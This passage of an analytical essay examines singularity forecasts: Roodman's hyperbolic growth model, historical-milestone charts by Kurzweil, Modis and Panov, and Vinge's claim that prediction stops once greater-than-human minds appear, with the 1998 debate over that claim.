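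For a simple hyperbola, the time left before t* is 1 divided by the product of e and the current growth rate. With e = 0.55 and growth at 3% a year, that is 60 years. A forecaster who accepts Roodman's exponent but starts from today's growth rate therefore gets a date in the 2080s.

### From explosion to implosion

Roodman uses a small example to show why growth accelerates in a standard economic model when output adds to technology as well as to the other inputs. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, since it amounts to building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology as well doubles output again. If every input grows in each generation by the amount of the previous output, the inputs go from 1 to 2 to 6 to 42, and output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 to 1,764.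 If technology stays at 1, output grows exponentially, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8.

This sum stays finite however long someone continues it, because each round takes a generation. It becomes infinite only when the rounds become infinitely short. Roodman accepts that real inventions take time to spread, and that this alone rules out infinite output. But output could still become very large.

Natural resources could turn the predicted explosion into a collapse. Roodman added to his model a stock of resources that sunlight slowly replenishes and production depletes. At first the extra input helps, and takeoff comes about a thousand years sooner. Then the growing economy uses up resources much faster than they recover, the stock collapses, and output falls to nearly nothing. He hopes this is unrealistic, because his equations hold people's behaviour fixed, and people would change it as resources ran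 short. The simulation still shows that a model can match the long acceleration of the past without reaching infinity.

Roodman takes the infinity in 2047 as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could shoot up, crash or do some of each, but he does not predict any particular event for that year. He thinks that if the old pattern continues, another economic explosion will come, most plausibly through AI. In his view, a stable model of long-run development is unrealistic and leaves out something important.

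The long record supports Roodman's equation better than the recent one does. The growth rate of world output has changed enormously over ten thousand years, which a model with a fixed rate cannot explain. But over the last sixty years, a fixed rate has forecast output much better than Roodman's equation has.

### A few jumps or one smooth curve

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson instead divides the same history into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own constant growth rate. The world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and every 900 years under farming. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson puts the doubling time over the last century at about 15 years. He thinks the move from farming to industry is still under way and the doubling time will fall to about six years.

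If the next change in growth mode resembles the earlier ones, it will be sudden. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects one within a century or so. It would take less than five years, and the economy would then double every month or faster. Roodman points out that a series of such changes would also end in a singularity, because infinitely many modes fit into a finite time if each lasts a hundredth as long as the one before.

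On Roodman's curve, growth should have kept accelerating after 1960. In Hanson's account, decades of steady growth are normal and don't help predict when the next growth mode will start. The recent slowdown is therefore easier to reconcile with Hanson's account, but he has only two past transitions from which to estimate the third.

The ancient figures cannot settle the matter, because growth rates are much harder to recover than totals. Two of the population series that Kremer used illustrate this:

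| Period | Growth per year, McEvedy and Jones | Growth per year, Deevey |
|---|---|---|
| From the first farmers to 4000 BCE | 0.009% | 0.070% |
| 4000 BCE to the year 1 | 0.080% | 0.011% |

The first row starts in 10,000 BCE for McEvedy and Jones and in 8000 BCE for Deevey. In the left column, growth speeds up as the population rises, as a hyperbola requires. In the right column, growth rises sharply when farming arrives and then almost stops, which looks like a jump between growth modes. The series differ because McEvedy and Jones estimate the world population in 4000 BCE at 7 million, while Deevey estimates it at 86.5 million.

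Kremer's regression gives nearly the same estimate for both series, about half a percentage point of growth per billion people. He takes this to mean that errors in the data do not matter much. But ancient populations and growth rates were so small that the last few centuries largely determine the result, and both series show the industrial revolution in those centuries.

Output figures involve still more guesswork. DeLong (1998) estimated world output back to a million BCE, and Hanson (2000) used that series in a later version of his paper. DeLong estimated early incomes by assuming that the relation between income and population growth from roughly 1850 to 1950 also held in the distant past. Roodman objects that people in those hundred years were escaping the conditions that had governed earlier populations.

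In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, argues that the figures for most of the period before 1500 are too unreliable to support a smooth acceleration. Without those figures, much of the case rests on the industrial revolution, which could have been a single change with its own causes. McEvedy and Jones, whose population figures both Kremer and Roodman use, openly acknowledged the problem. Roodman quotes them as saying, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often".

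Roodman had tested for such errors by scaling his older figures down and then up, with larger changes for the earliest dates. This moved the explosion year only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. But each time he shifted all the figures in the same direction. Garfinkel worries about errors that vary from one date to the next, as the differences between Deevey's figures and those of McEvedy and Jones do. Such errors can reverse the order of fast and slow periods.

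In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman concedes that the data are too poor for elaborate mathematics to be clearly better than informal argument. But he also makes the fair point that a modeller who adds an error term without saying how the errors arise can fit any shape, even the Manhattan skyline. A modeller should specify how large the errors should be and how they should follow one another, so that the model can fail. Roodman's own model fails this test, with a run of high values in the nineteenth century and low ones since 1990. A jump followed by steady growth would produce that pattern.

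Discarding the ancient data does not prove Hanson right either, because the same doubtful figures show the stagnation of the first millennium, which is one of the main pieces of evidence against a smooth curve.

### Why the acceleration stopped

More recent figures are good enough to date the end of the acceleration. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, lists the successive doublings of world output since the year 1 in *Hyperbolic growth*:

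| Doubling ends in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

Up to 1975, each doubling of world output took on average 55% as long as the one before. If that had continued, all the remaining doublings would have taken about 18 years in total, and output would have become infinite around 1993. Instead, the next doubling took longer than the one before. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century fell far behind the long-run trend.

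The essayist Scott Alexander, drawing on conversations with Christiano, offered an explanation in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). For most of history, extra output fed extra people, and some of those people had new ideas that raised output further. Around 1960 the link from output to population broke because richer families had fewer children, so economic growth no longer brought a matching increase in the number of inventors. In Alexander's view, AI could repair the link, because money can buy more machines that do research even if it no longer leads to more births.

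This could happen with Kremer's values for φ, because growth changes from hyperbolic to steady once family size stops following income. Roodman's model allows a further check because it includes an exponent for the effect of existing technology on the next advance, which is negative if each discovery makes later ones harder. With his illustrative values, the economy tends to explode as long as this exponent is above -9. He puts its recent American value at about -3, so output would explode even though ideas are getting harder to find.

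But that calculation still assumes that higher output leads to more people. If population grows at a fixed rate instead, Roodman's formula puts the threshold at about -1.6. An exponent of -3 is then on the stable side of the threshold, and output settles down to growing about twice as fast as population. These values are only illustrative, but they support Alexander's account. Growth equations for AI research explore what happens if machines do the work that the additional people would have done.

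The year 1960 is less convincing as a turning point for the richest countries. Output per head in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, without a sustained acceleration before 1960 or an abrupt stop after it. Part of the world's acceleration came from other countries industrialising and catching up, which they can do only once. Falling birth rates probably explain much of the slowdown in total output growth, but they do not explain why growth in the richest countries was already so steady.

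### Solow's objection and the exact value

Robert Solow, whose theory of growth from the 1950s is still the standard starting point, stated the economists' objection to infinite growth in 1994. He accepted that a quantity might eventually pass every limit, but objected to saying, as Roodman quotes him, that it "will exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

The objection applies even to a very small departure from exponential growth, because a smaller e only postpones the date at which output becomes infinite. For an economy that now grows at 3% a year, this takes 67 years if e = 0.5, 667 years if e = 0.05, and about 3,300 years if e = 0.01. Solow's own model avoids this by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates that nothing in the economy affects.

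In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for direct signs of an approaching explosion. In his model, growth takes off if information and computing can replace other inputs easily enough, and signs of this should appear beforehand in measures such as productivity growth. Most of his tests were negative, including the one for accelerating productivity, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the current generation of AI systems, so the results are evidence against an explosion already under way at the time, but provide little evidence about a later one.

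Defenders of accelerating growth reply that a constant growth rate needs an unlikely coincidence, because e in the simple equation has to be exactly zero. Any value above zero takes output to infinity on a finite date, and any value below zero makes growth slow down for ever. Roodman, following Jakub Growiec, shows that the same holds when several inputs feed one another. With his illustrative values, steady growth requires the technology exponent to equal exactly -9, and no economic theory explains why it should.

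Solow's model has constant growth only because he assumed that technology and labour grow at constant rates. Jones suggested that steady population growth might explain why economic growth is constant. But American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and growth in output per head did not fall with it.

The reply is a good argument against the idea that exponential growth is a natural law and acceleration an anomaly, but it gives much less support to a date such as 2047. If e were 0.01, an economy growing at 3% today would be growing at 3.1% in a century, and no statistician could distinguish e from zero. Growth can therefore look exponential for hundreds of years without any coincidence if e is small. For an explosion to happen by the middle of this century, e would have to be about as large now as Roodman's average over twelve thousand years, and growth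 would have to return soon to the curve it left around 1960.

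## Charts of historical milestones that converge on a date

Population and output are quantities that someone could in principle have counted at the time, however poor the ancient figures are. Other singularity forecasts instead start with a list of the great turning points of evolution and history, from the first cells to the internet, and use only the time between one and the next. These gaps shrink towards the present, and the forecast is the date at which they would shrink to zero.

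The best-known example is the "Countdown to Singularity" in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, a page on the book's website, the horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time to the next event. Another chart in the book uses 27 turning points chosen by Theodore Modis, an analyst of growth curves. His list puts the Industrial Revolution 225 years before 2000 and the next entry (modern physics, cars and aeroplanes) 100 years before, so the point for the Industrial Revolution is 225 across and 125 up. When both axes are logarithmic, with each equal step multiplying the number of years by ten, the points fall close to a straight line from the origin of the Milky Way to the twentieth century.

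Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, but that date comes from a projection of computing power. Others took the dates from the milestones themselves.

### Dates from two lists

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divided 1 by each gap, a step he credits to the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. A gap of 100 years becomes a rate of 0.01 turning points a year. For Modis's list the best fit is

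rate = 2.054 / (2029 - t)

This is a hyperbola that runs to infinity at t* = 2029. It implies that after each turning point, the next one comes when 49% of the time left before 2029 has passed. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential, but Korotayev points out that an exponential curve would not reach infinity on any date.

Panov had drawn up his own list of 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Korotayev fitted it with the equation 1.886 / (2027 - t). Each equation accounts for 99.9% of the variation in its list.

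Korotayev takes the date in the late 2020s as a sign of an inflection point, after which change slows down, rather than a point at which progress accelerates without limit. He thinks the slowdown has already begun. He compares it to world population, which stopped following its hyperbolic curve decades before the date when that curve would have reached infinity.

### Modis's opposite forecast

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) went further and forecast a decline. He combined 128 events since the domestication of fire from sources including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer and 25 suggestions from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. The events cluster into 14 milestones, the latest being AI in 2023.

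He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all 14 are equally important, which gives

added complexity = constant / gap

Apart from the constant, this is the rate that Korotayev plotted. But Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to it, with the milestone number on the horizontal axis. The curve peaks between the thirteenth milestone (the internet and the sequencing of the human genome) and the fourteenth (AI). He therefore expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, another between 2085 and 2092, and increasingly long gaps between milestones after that.

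The early milestones can't be used to choose between the two forecasts. On a hyperbola, the rate rises by a constant factor from each milestone to the next, and Modis finds the same pattern up to the Renaissance. His curve bends only after that, and he acknowledges that the six latest milestones heavily influence the fit. The decline after the peak is entirely extrapolation, because the last milestone with a known gap, the thirteenth, comes before the peak. He had earlier expected AI by 2033, but now dates it to 2023.

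Korotayev's equation does no better if taken literally. Starting from the internet in 1995, it predicts the next turning points in 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis counts one in that period. A supporter of the equation could name three more, because the method has no agreed standard for what counts as a turning point, which is a serious weakness.

### How a steady history produces a straight line

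The choice of events can create the acceleration. Suppose that important inventions come steadily, one every ten years for a thousand years. A historian in 1900 has room for five and wants to cover the whole period without neglecting recent times, so she picks those made 10, 30, 90, 270 and 810 years earlier. A historian in 2000 follows the same rule, counting back from 2000.

| Years before the list was made | List made in 1900 | List made in 2000 | Years to the next entry |
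|---|---|---|---|
| 810 | 1090 | 1190 | 540 |
| 270 | 1630 | 1730 | 180 |
| 90 | 1810 | 1910 | 60 |
| 30 | 1870 | 1970 | 20 |
| 10 | 1890 | 1990 | not yet known |

The gap after each entry is two thirds of that entry's distance from the present, so the points fall exactly on a straight line on logarithmic axes. Each gap is also a third of the one before. If the pattern continued past the last entry, the next gaps would be 6.7, 2.2 and 0.7 years and so on, adding up to ten years. The first list therefore converges on 1900 and the second on 2000, although the pace of invention never changed. The second list drops the inventions of 1810, 1870 and 1890, leaving nothing between 1730 and 1910.

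*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post about Kurzweil's use of Modis's data, gives the general argument. If a list maker spaces events evenly along a logarithmic timeline, each event's distance from the present is a fixed multiple of the next one's, so the gap between them is proportional to that distance. The post suggests that someone in 1600 would have listed as many world-changing events in the preceding century as people now list for the twentieth, while a list maker today would reduce them all to "the Reformation".

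In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber finds the same pattern in his own list of turning points and then questions it. The list runs from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the personal computer, and each event's distance from 2040 is half that of the one before. He imagines a historian in 1525 looking back on printing in Europe (around 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. The gaps halve, so history converges on 1540. Schmidhuber suggests the pattern may arise because people and societies give equal space in memory to longer stretches of time the further back they look. He also discloses that he was born in 1963 and would like to see 2040, which may have influenced his choice of events.

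The axes also make the line look better, because an event's distance from the present affects both of them. The next event on the list must also lie in the past, so the gap between the two can never be longer than that distance. In Modis's 27 entries, the gap ranges from 34% to 90% of the distance, but this variation is hard to see on a chart that covers more than eight powers of ten. Even if every gap were off by a factor of two, some too long and others too short, a straight line would still explain about 98% of the variation, so a fit of 99.9% is much less impressive than it sounds.

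Billions of years of data don't narrow down the predicted date, t*, very much. Moving t* from 2000 to 2029 changes its distance from the invention of farming by 0.3%, and from the Industrial Revolution by 13%. The last few milestones therefore largely determine the date, and they are the ones later historians are most likely to revise.

Modis has considered whether the crowding is only a matter of perception. When a woman told him that he should have included Facebook, he wondered whether people in a thousand years would know what it was. He argues that a handful of supremely important events should still be remembered, and that few such events since the Renaissance can already have been forgotten. That is plausible for the events on his list, but his calculation is also based on their being equally important, and nobody knows whether AI and the internet will still seem as important as fire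 in a thousand years.

### The agreement between independent lists

Defenders have a better reply, which is that Modis's and Panov's lists give almost the same equation. Korotayev found that the two men, Modis in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, had worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Only one entry has nearly the same name and date in both lists, and the lists barely correspond between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Korotayev had doubted many of the entries and dates, and says he began to take the work seriously only when the equations nearly matched.

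This is good evidence that neither man copied the other or adjusted his list to reach a particular date, but much weaker evidence of a law of evolution. The men made their lists within a few years of each other, and both lists had to cover billions of years and include recent events. The invented lists show that these requirements are enough to produce a hyperbola whichever events a list maker chooses. If the curve came from the spacing, we would expect two lists with such different contents to produce nearly the same curve. Independent lists made in 1600 and 1800 that also pointed to the 2020s would be far more persuasive.

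The agreement on the date also depends on using Korotayev's method for both lists. Panov had calculated 2004 from his own list, estimating that each phase of history was 2.67 times shorter than the one before. In 2001, Sergey Grinchenko used a similar series and got 1981.

### Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near

The writer Kevin Kelly made a more general objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on The Technium. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, he found that the singularity should already be happening. Kelly replied that it would have seemed so at any time. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. Kelly argued that an exponential has no special point, so its steep part moves with the viewer, as in Altman's remark about progress.

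Kelly's argument holds for exponentials but not for true hyperbolas, whose t* is fixed. If a population follows a hyperbola, careful observers in 1800 and 1900 should calculate roughly the same date. The milestone chart has the shape of a hyperbola, so his argument does not refute it. Franklin's chart would have pointed to 1800 because he would have measured time back from that year and chosen his own events.

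Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that Drum's extension was invalid. On a logarithmic scale of years before the present, 10 years is followed by 1 year, then a tenth of a year, and the present never appears, so no extension of the line can reach a future date. Kurzweil wrote that the charts were meant only to show that change had accelerated.

He also had a good answer about exponentials. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 20,000 connected computers, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed ordinary life, even though the curve looks the same in both places. An exponential can therefore yield a meaningful date if it crosses a threshold set by something outside the curve, such as the computing power of a human brain.

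Kurzweil's 2045 is one such date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by then we "will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) traces the date to his forecast that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 operations a second. The computing capacity built each year would then be a billion times that of all human brains. Kurzweil did not explain why the threshold should be a billion rather than a million or a trillion. At the growth rate he projected for computing per dollar, either choice would shift the date by six or seven years.

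Progress has also fallen behind the projection. By Kurzweil's own figures, a thousand dollars bought about a hundredth of the computing in 2023 that he had forecast. *Halfway to the Singularity* suggests that even 10^19 operations a second would be optimistic for 2045. It also reports that volunteers on the web forum LessWrong graded his 1999 forecasts, judging 42% of those for 2009 correct but only 24% of those for 2019. Many of the failed forecasts for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction but too early with the date.

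### Whether progress has accelerated at all

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejects the premise these forecasts share, that progress is accelerating. He compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, antibiotics and the computer, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen the information age and the birth-control pill, but thought he had witnessed less progress than she had.

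Nordmann's comparison is not quite fair, since he sets about fifty years against her eighty, and he wrote long before today's AI systems. One reader answered with a long list of changes since 1957, from pocket calculators to container shipping. Neither list settles the matter, because each depends on what its author finds impressive. Figures for the whole economy are harder to cherry-pick, and they support Nordmann's view. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that American productivity rose by 112% from 1950 to 1984 but only 73% from 1985 to 2019. It also notes that the top speed of travel has hardly changed for seventy years.

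### The date in a model of new combinations

The most careful recent study of the milestone lists offers a reason why turning points might accelerate, but rejects the use of their dates as forecasts. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, assume that new things arise as combinations of existing ones. With M things there are roughly 2^M possible combinations. If larger combinations succeed less often, the number of turning points grows as

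dM/dt = ν e^(βM)

where ν and β are constants. The rate of turning points is then a hyperbola, as Korotayev found. Their total rises only as the logarithm of 1/(t* - t), unlike the total population in von Foerster's equation, which is itself a hyperbola. Bellina and colleagues therefore reject the idea that one process produced both curves. Their theory does not remove the doubt about the lists, since they fit it to the events that Modis and Panov chose.

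Bellina and colleagues distinguish two common interpretations of t*. Some writers take it as a warning that growth must slow beforehand, while others, especially in Big History (the study of the cosmos, life and humanity as a single story), expect a great transition around that date. Bellina's group objects that the equations contain nothing that could cause either one. A slowdown would come from limits such as scarce resources, which the equations omit. The group regards it as a coincidence that an earlier fit to income per head put t* in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008.

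Bellina and colleagues get 2058, give or take 18 years, for Modis's list and 2016, give or take 3 years, for Panov's. The second date had passed before they published. They attribute the difference from Korotayev's 2029 to the sensitivity of t* to where a list ends, but part of it comes from a dating error. Modis counted his dates back from 2000, while Bellina and colleagues count the same figures back from 2020, which moves the internet to 2015. Correcting this changes 2058 to 2038.

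They also argue that the singularity comes from treating time as continuous. A model that advances in fixed time steps has no t*, as in Roodman's example with one round per generation. As an illustration, they use a step-by-step version to forecast the next two turning points on Modis's list, in 2045 and about 2065. The second date is later than their t*.

The general argument is correct, but the illustration does not support it. Each step in the forecast lasts only until the next turning point, so the steps shrink too. Starting from the entry dated 1970, the gaps are 45, 30, 20 and 13 years, each about 66% of the one before. If they keep shrinking at that rate, they add up to about 133 years, so the turning points still converge, but around 2103. Removing the singularity would require a minimum time between turning points, and the lists provide no estimate of it.

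## Vinge's claim that prediction itself stops

Most of the dates so far mark when a quantity, such as the number of people, dollars or turning points per year, would become infinite. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, instead gave dates for the arrival of minds greater than ours, the point beyond which he claimed we could not predict.

Vinge met this problem when writing fiction. In an account quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he says he never wrote the "important" sequel to one of his early stories, which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down when a writer has to imagine minds greater than ours.

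In January 1983 he put the idea into a column for the magazine *Omni*, comparing the coming change to the centre of a black hole. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the full case at a NASA symposium. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People will soon make minds greater than their own.
2. Those minds will drive progress from then on.
3. People cannot model minds greater than their own.
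4. So people's models of the future fail from that point on.

Vinge called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He based the premise that people cannot model greater minds on an analogy, that such minds would be to us as we are to animals.

### Vinge's dates and doubts

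Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Three of his four routes to greater-than-human intelligence depend on it: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", and very close links between people and machines. The fourth is biological improvement of the human brain.

The essay's abstract predicts that the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, by 2023. Vinge admits that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years. To avoid a forecast that always stays thirty years away, he adds that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is nearly the same range.

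He also wrote, "maybe it won't happen at all". Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people thought. If so, the machines of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak to match the brain. In this scenario, hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, though chips have kept improving since. People would enjoy a golden age of powerful gadgets, but no machine would become aware, and progress would end.

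In September 1998, in an online debate preserved in posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought a very sudden transition was most likely, followed by no singularity, with programmers never learning to manage complexity. He suggested watching how people built their largest systems. If they turned from conventional software engineering to unpredictable, biological methods, he would expect a singularity, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms. This was a good forecast, since developers now train neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, instead of writing out all their rules.

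The premise that people will make minds greater than their own is therefore an ordinary forecast, with a date and signs to look for. The other two premises need more argument than Vinge gave them.

### Would greater minds set the pace?

The debate was part of Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open discussion followed.

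Hanson doubted that faster thinking must mean faster progress. He noted that progress sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers became vastly faster over the last century with little effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that the total amount of computing might still have been too small to matter, but that in a few decades it could exceed the combined power of all human brains.

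The philosopher Max More accepted that machines would reach human level but expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". A superhuman mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. These constraints are a good reason to expect delays. They also make forecasting easier, because factories, budgets and laws would still shape events, and people have some experience of predicting those. But the delays would last only while superhuman minds depended on human institutions, and Vinge thought they would soon have their own infrastructure.

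### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The premise that people cannot model greater minds is partly right. Anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves. But they knew that it would try to win, and they could be more confident that it would win as they made it stronger. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this combination of less confidence about the actions and more confidence about the result Vingean uncertainty.

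Arbital illustrates the point with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you give every legal move a probability of being Deep Blue's choice. RandomBlue then picks a move at random, using your probabilities. Your probabilities for the next move are the same for both programs, yet you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play badly.

A surprising move also has opposite implications depending on your opponent. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than the ones you considered, and your position is worse than you believed. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So your beliefs about the result contain information that isn't in your beliefs about each move.

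*Belief in Intelligence* describes a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. A weak player who tries to guess the next move can only look for the best one, so she would guess the same move for either man in the same position, but she can still expect Kasparov to win.

The premise is therefore too strong. People can model a greater mind well enough to forecast what it will achieve if they know its goal. In a very simple game, such as noughts and crosses, they may even predict its moves. The best play in that game is already known, so even a superhuman player can't beat a careful child.

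Predicting greater minds is much harder in the real world than in chess. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be sure that it will not knock over the board. Outside chess, the options have no such limit. A forecaster would also have to know what the greater minds wanted, whereas a chess player can assume that the opponent wants to win.

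Some forecasts are possible without knowing the goal. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could work out that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Most goals require energy and materials, so it is easier to forecast that greater minds will gather these than how they will use them.

### The replies from 1998

Vinge's comparison with animals drew several objections. Finney argued that even insects predict people in the few respects that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and cockroaches thrive in our houses. People might likewise predict a few simple things about greater minds. This is true, but Finney's examples are all species that survived. Many others had instincts that didn't protect them from people, and died out.

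Hanson thought that the size of the gap in intelligence did not matter. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can reason about minds in general, including minds more capable than their own. Groups also understand things that no single member does. He thought the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point at which prediction stops. He complained that many clever people had stopped thinking about the future once it was called "unknowable".

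Vinge conceded that he had no decisive answer and had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and found it hard to object to the milder phrase "qualitatively less understandable". But Hanson's argument mainly shows that people could understand a greater mind if someone explained it to them, while a forecaster has to anticipate that mind before it exists, with nobody to explain it.

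The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that calling the future unpredictable is a much stronger claim than saying we do not know it, because it means that nobody can find out. If that were so, people would have no reason to steer towards a good outcome, because they could not tell which present actions would help. He predicted that a superhuman civilisation would spread into space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent powers competed, people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. If the builders gave the new minds the values they intended, people could use those values to predict what the minds would do with the world.

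Some of these predictions are more secure than others. The speed of light limits every mind, and competition puts the wasteful at a disadvantage, whoever they are. Bostrom acknowledged that a forecast based on the builders' values works only if the builders make no serious mistake. Even then, we could know that a civilisation wanted as much pleasure as possible without knowing what it would build.

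Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, gave more examples of physical limits. No future technology is likely to send signals faster than light, and quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. He also sensibly proposed calling something predictable if a forecaster has grounds to think some outcomes more likely than others. The result of the 1996 American presidential election was predictable in this sense, although nobody could be certain of it.

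By that standard, Vinge's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Forecasts that depend on how people behave may fail once people are no longer in charge, but forecasts that depend on physics could still hold. The prediction horizon would therefore depend on the question.

### Three schools of thought

Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), distinguished three schools of thought that discussions of the singularity tend to conflate. Each school makes a modest core claim and a strong one.

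| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds greater than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything after such minds appear |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and intelligence surges far past the human level |

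Yudkowsky says that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out any such prediction. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because superhuman designers should not keep to the pace of human designers.

Vinge drew on all three. He used the hardware trend to predict when greater-than-human minds would arrive, which causes no conflict, since the trend has to hold only until then. But he also predicted that progress would become much more rapid after they arrived. That is a forecast about the period he said could not be predicted, so his essay is consistent only if some prediction about that period is possible.

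### How to score a horizon

Hanson eventually gave up trying to focus the 1998 debate. He complained that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" (Finney et al.). Yudkowsky thought Vinge was right, but told Hanson that a proper debate required a specific model with assumptions people could challenge.

The same vagueness makes the forecast difficult to grade. If no mind greater than ours exists in 2031, Vinge was wrong about the date. If one does exist, he was right about the date and about the event that he said would trigger the change. But his claim that models then fail cannot earn him any further credit, because a boom, a collapse and an uneventful decade are all compatible with it. Growth figures can contradict a forecast of 3% growth, but not a forecast that nobody can forecast growth. Even the date is hard to grade exactly, since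 Vinge said that he would be "surprised" instead of giving a probability.

A horizon may also move. Michael Lorrey, another participant, argued that the singularity will always lie in the future, because people whose intelligence grows with their technology will also see further ahead. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it as a horizon. He kept his own term because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human. He also doubted that "we" would be the ones to come out on the other side, just as it seems odd to call a child an enhanced embryo. Nobody can prove Lorrey wrong by reaching the horizon, since it always stays ahead, but Vinge's claim can be tested at the end of 2030, at least for people whose minds have stayed the same.

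Some limits on prediction can be measured even though they move forward with the forecaster. In AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, two balls set off on almost the same path towards a set of round disks. According to AI Impacts, each bounce makes the error in a ball's position about five times larger. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to the size of the disks. Measuring five times more accurately would let the player predict only one more bounce. But if she could measure the ball again after every bounce, she could always predict about 12 bounces ahead and would never reach a point where prediction stopped. The same limit would apply to a superhuman player.

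Vinge's prediction horizon is supposed to stay at one event, no matter how close people get to it, which makes his claim bolder and, in principle, easier to test.

### When old trends stop helping

Vinge's claim is more defensible as a claim about how widely the possible outcomes spread than as a claim that the future is unknowable. Suppose world output is growing by 3% a year, and a forecaster wants to know how large it will be ten years after greater-than-human minds appear. She thinks three outcomes are equally likely: a catastrophe destroys the economy, growth continues as before, or output doubles every year. Output would then be 0, 1.34 or 1,024 times its starting size.

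Now she learns that the old growth rate was really 2%. The middle figure falls to 1.22 and the other two do not change. She can still assign probabilities, so prediction has not stopped. But the past trend, which was her best guide while people were in charge, is now almost no help in predicting the answer.

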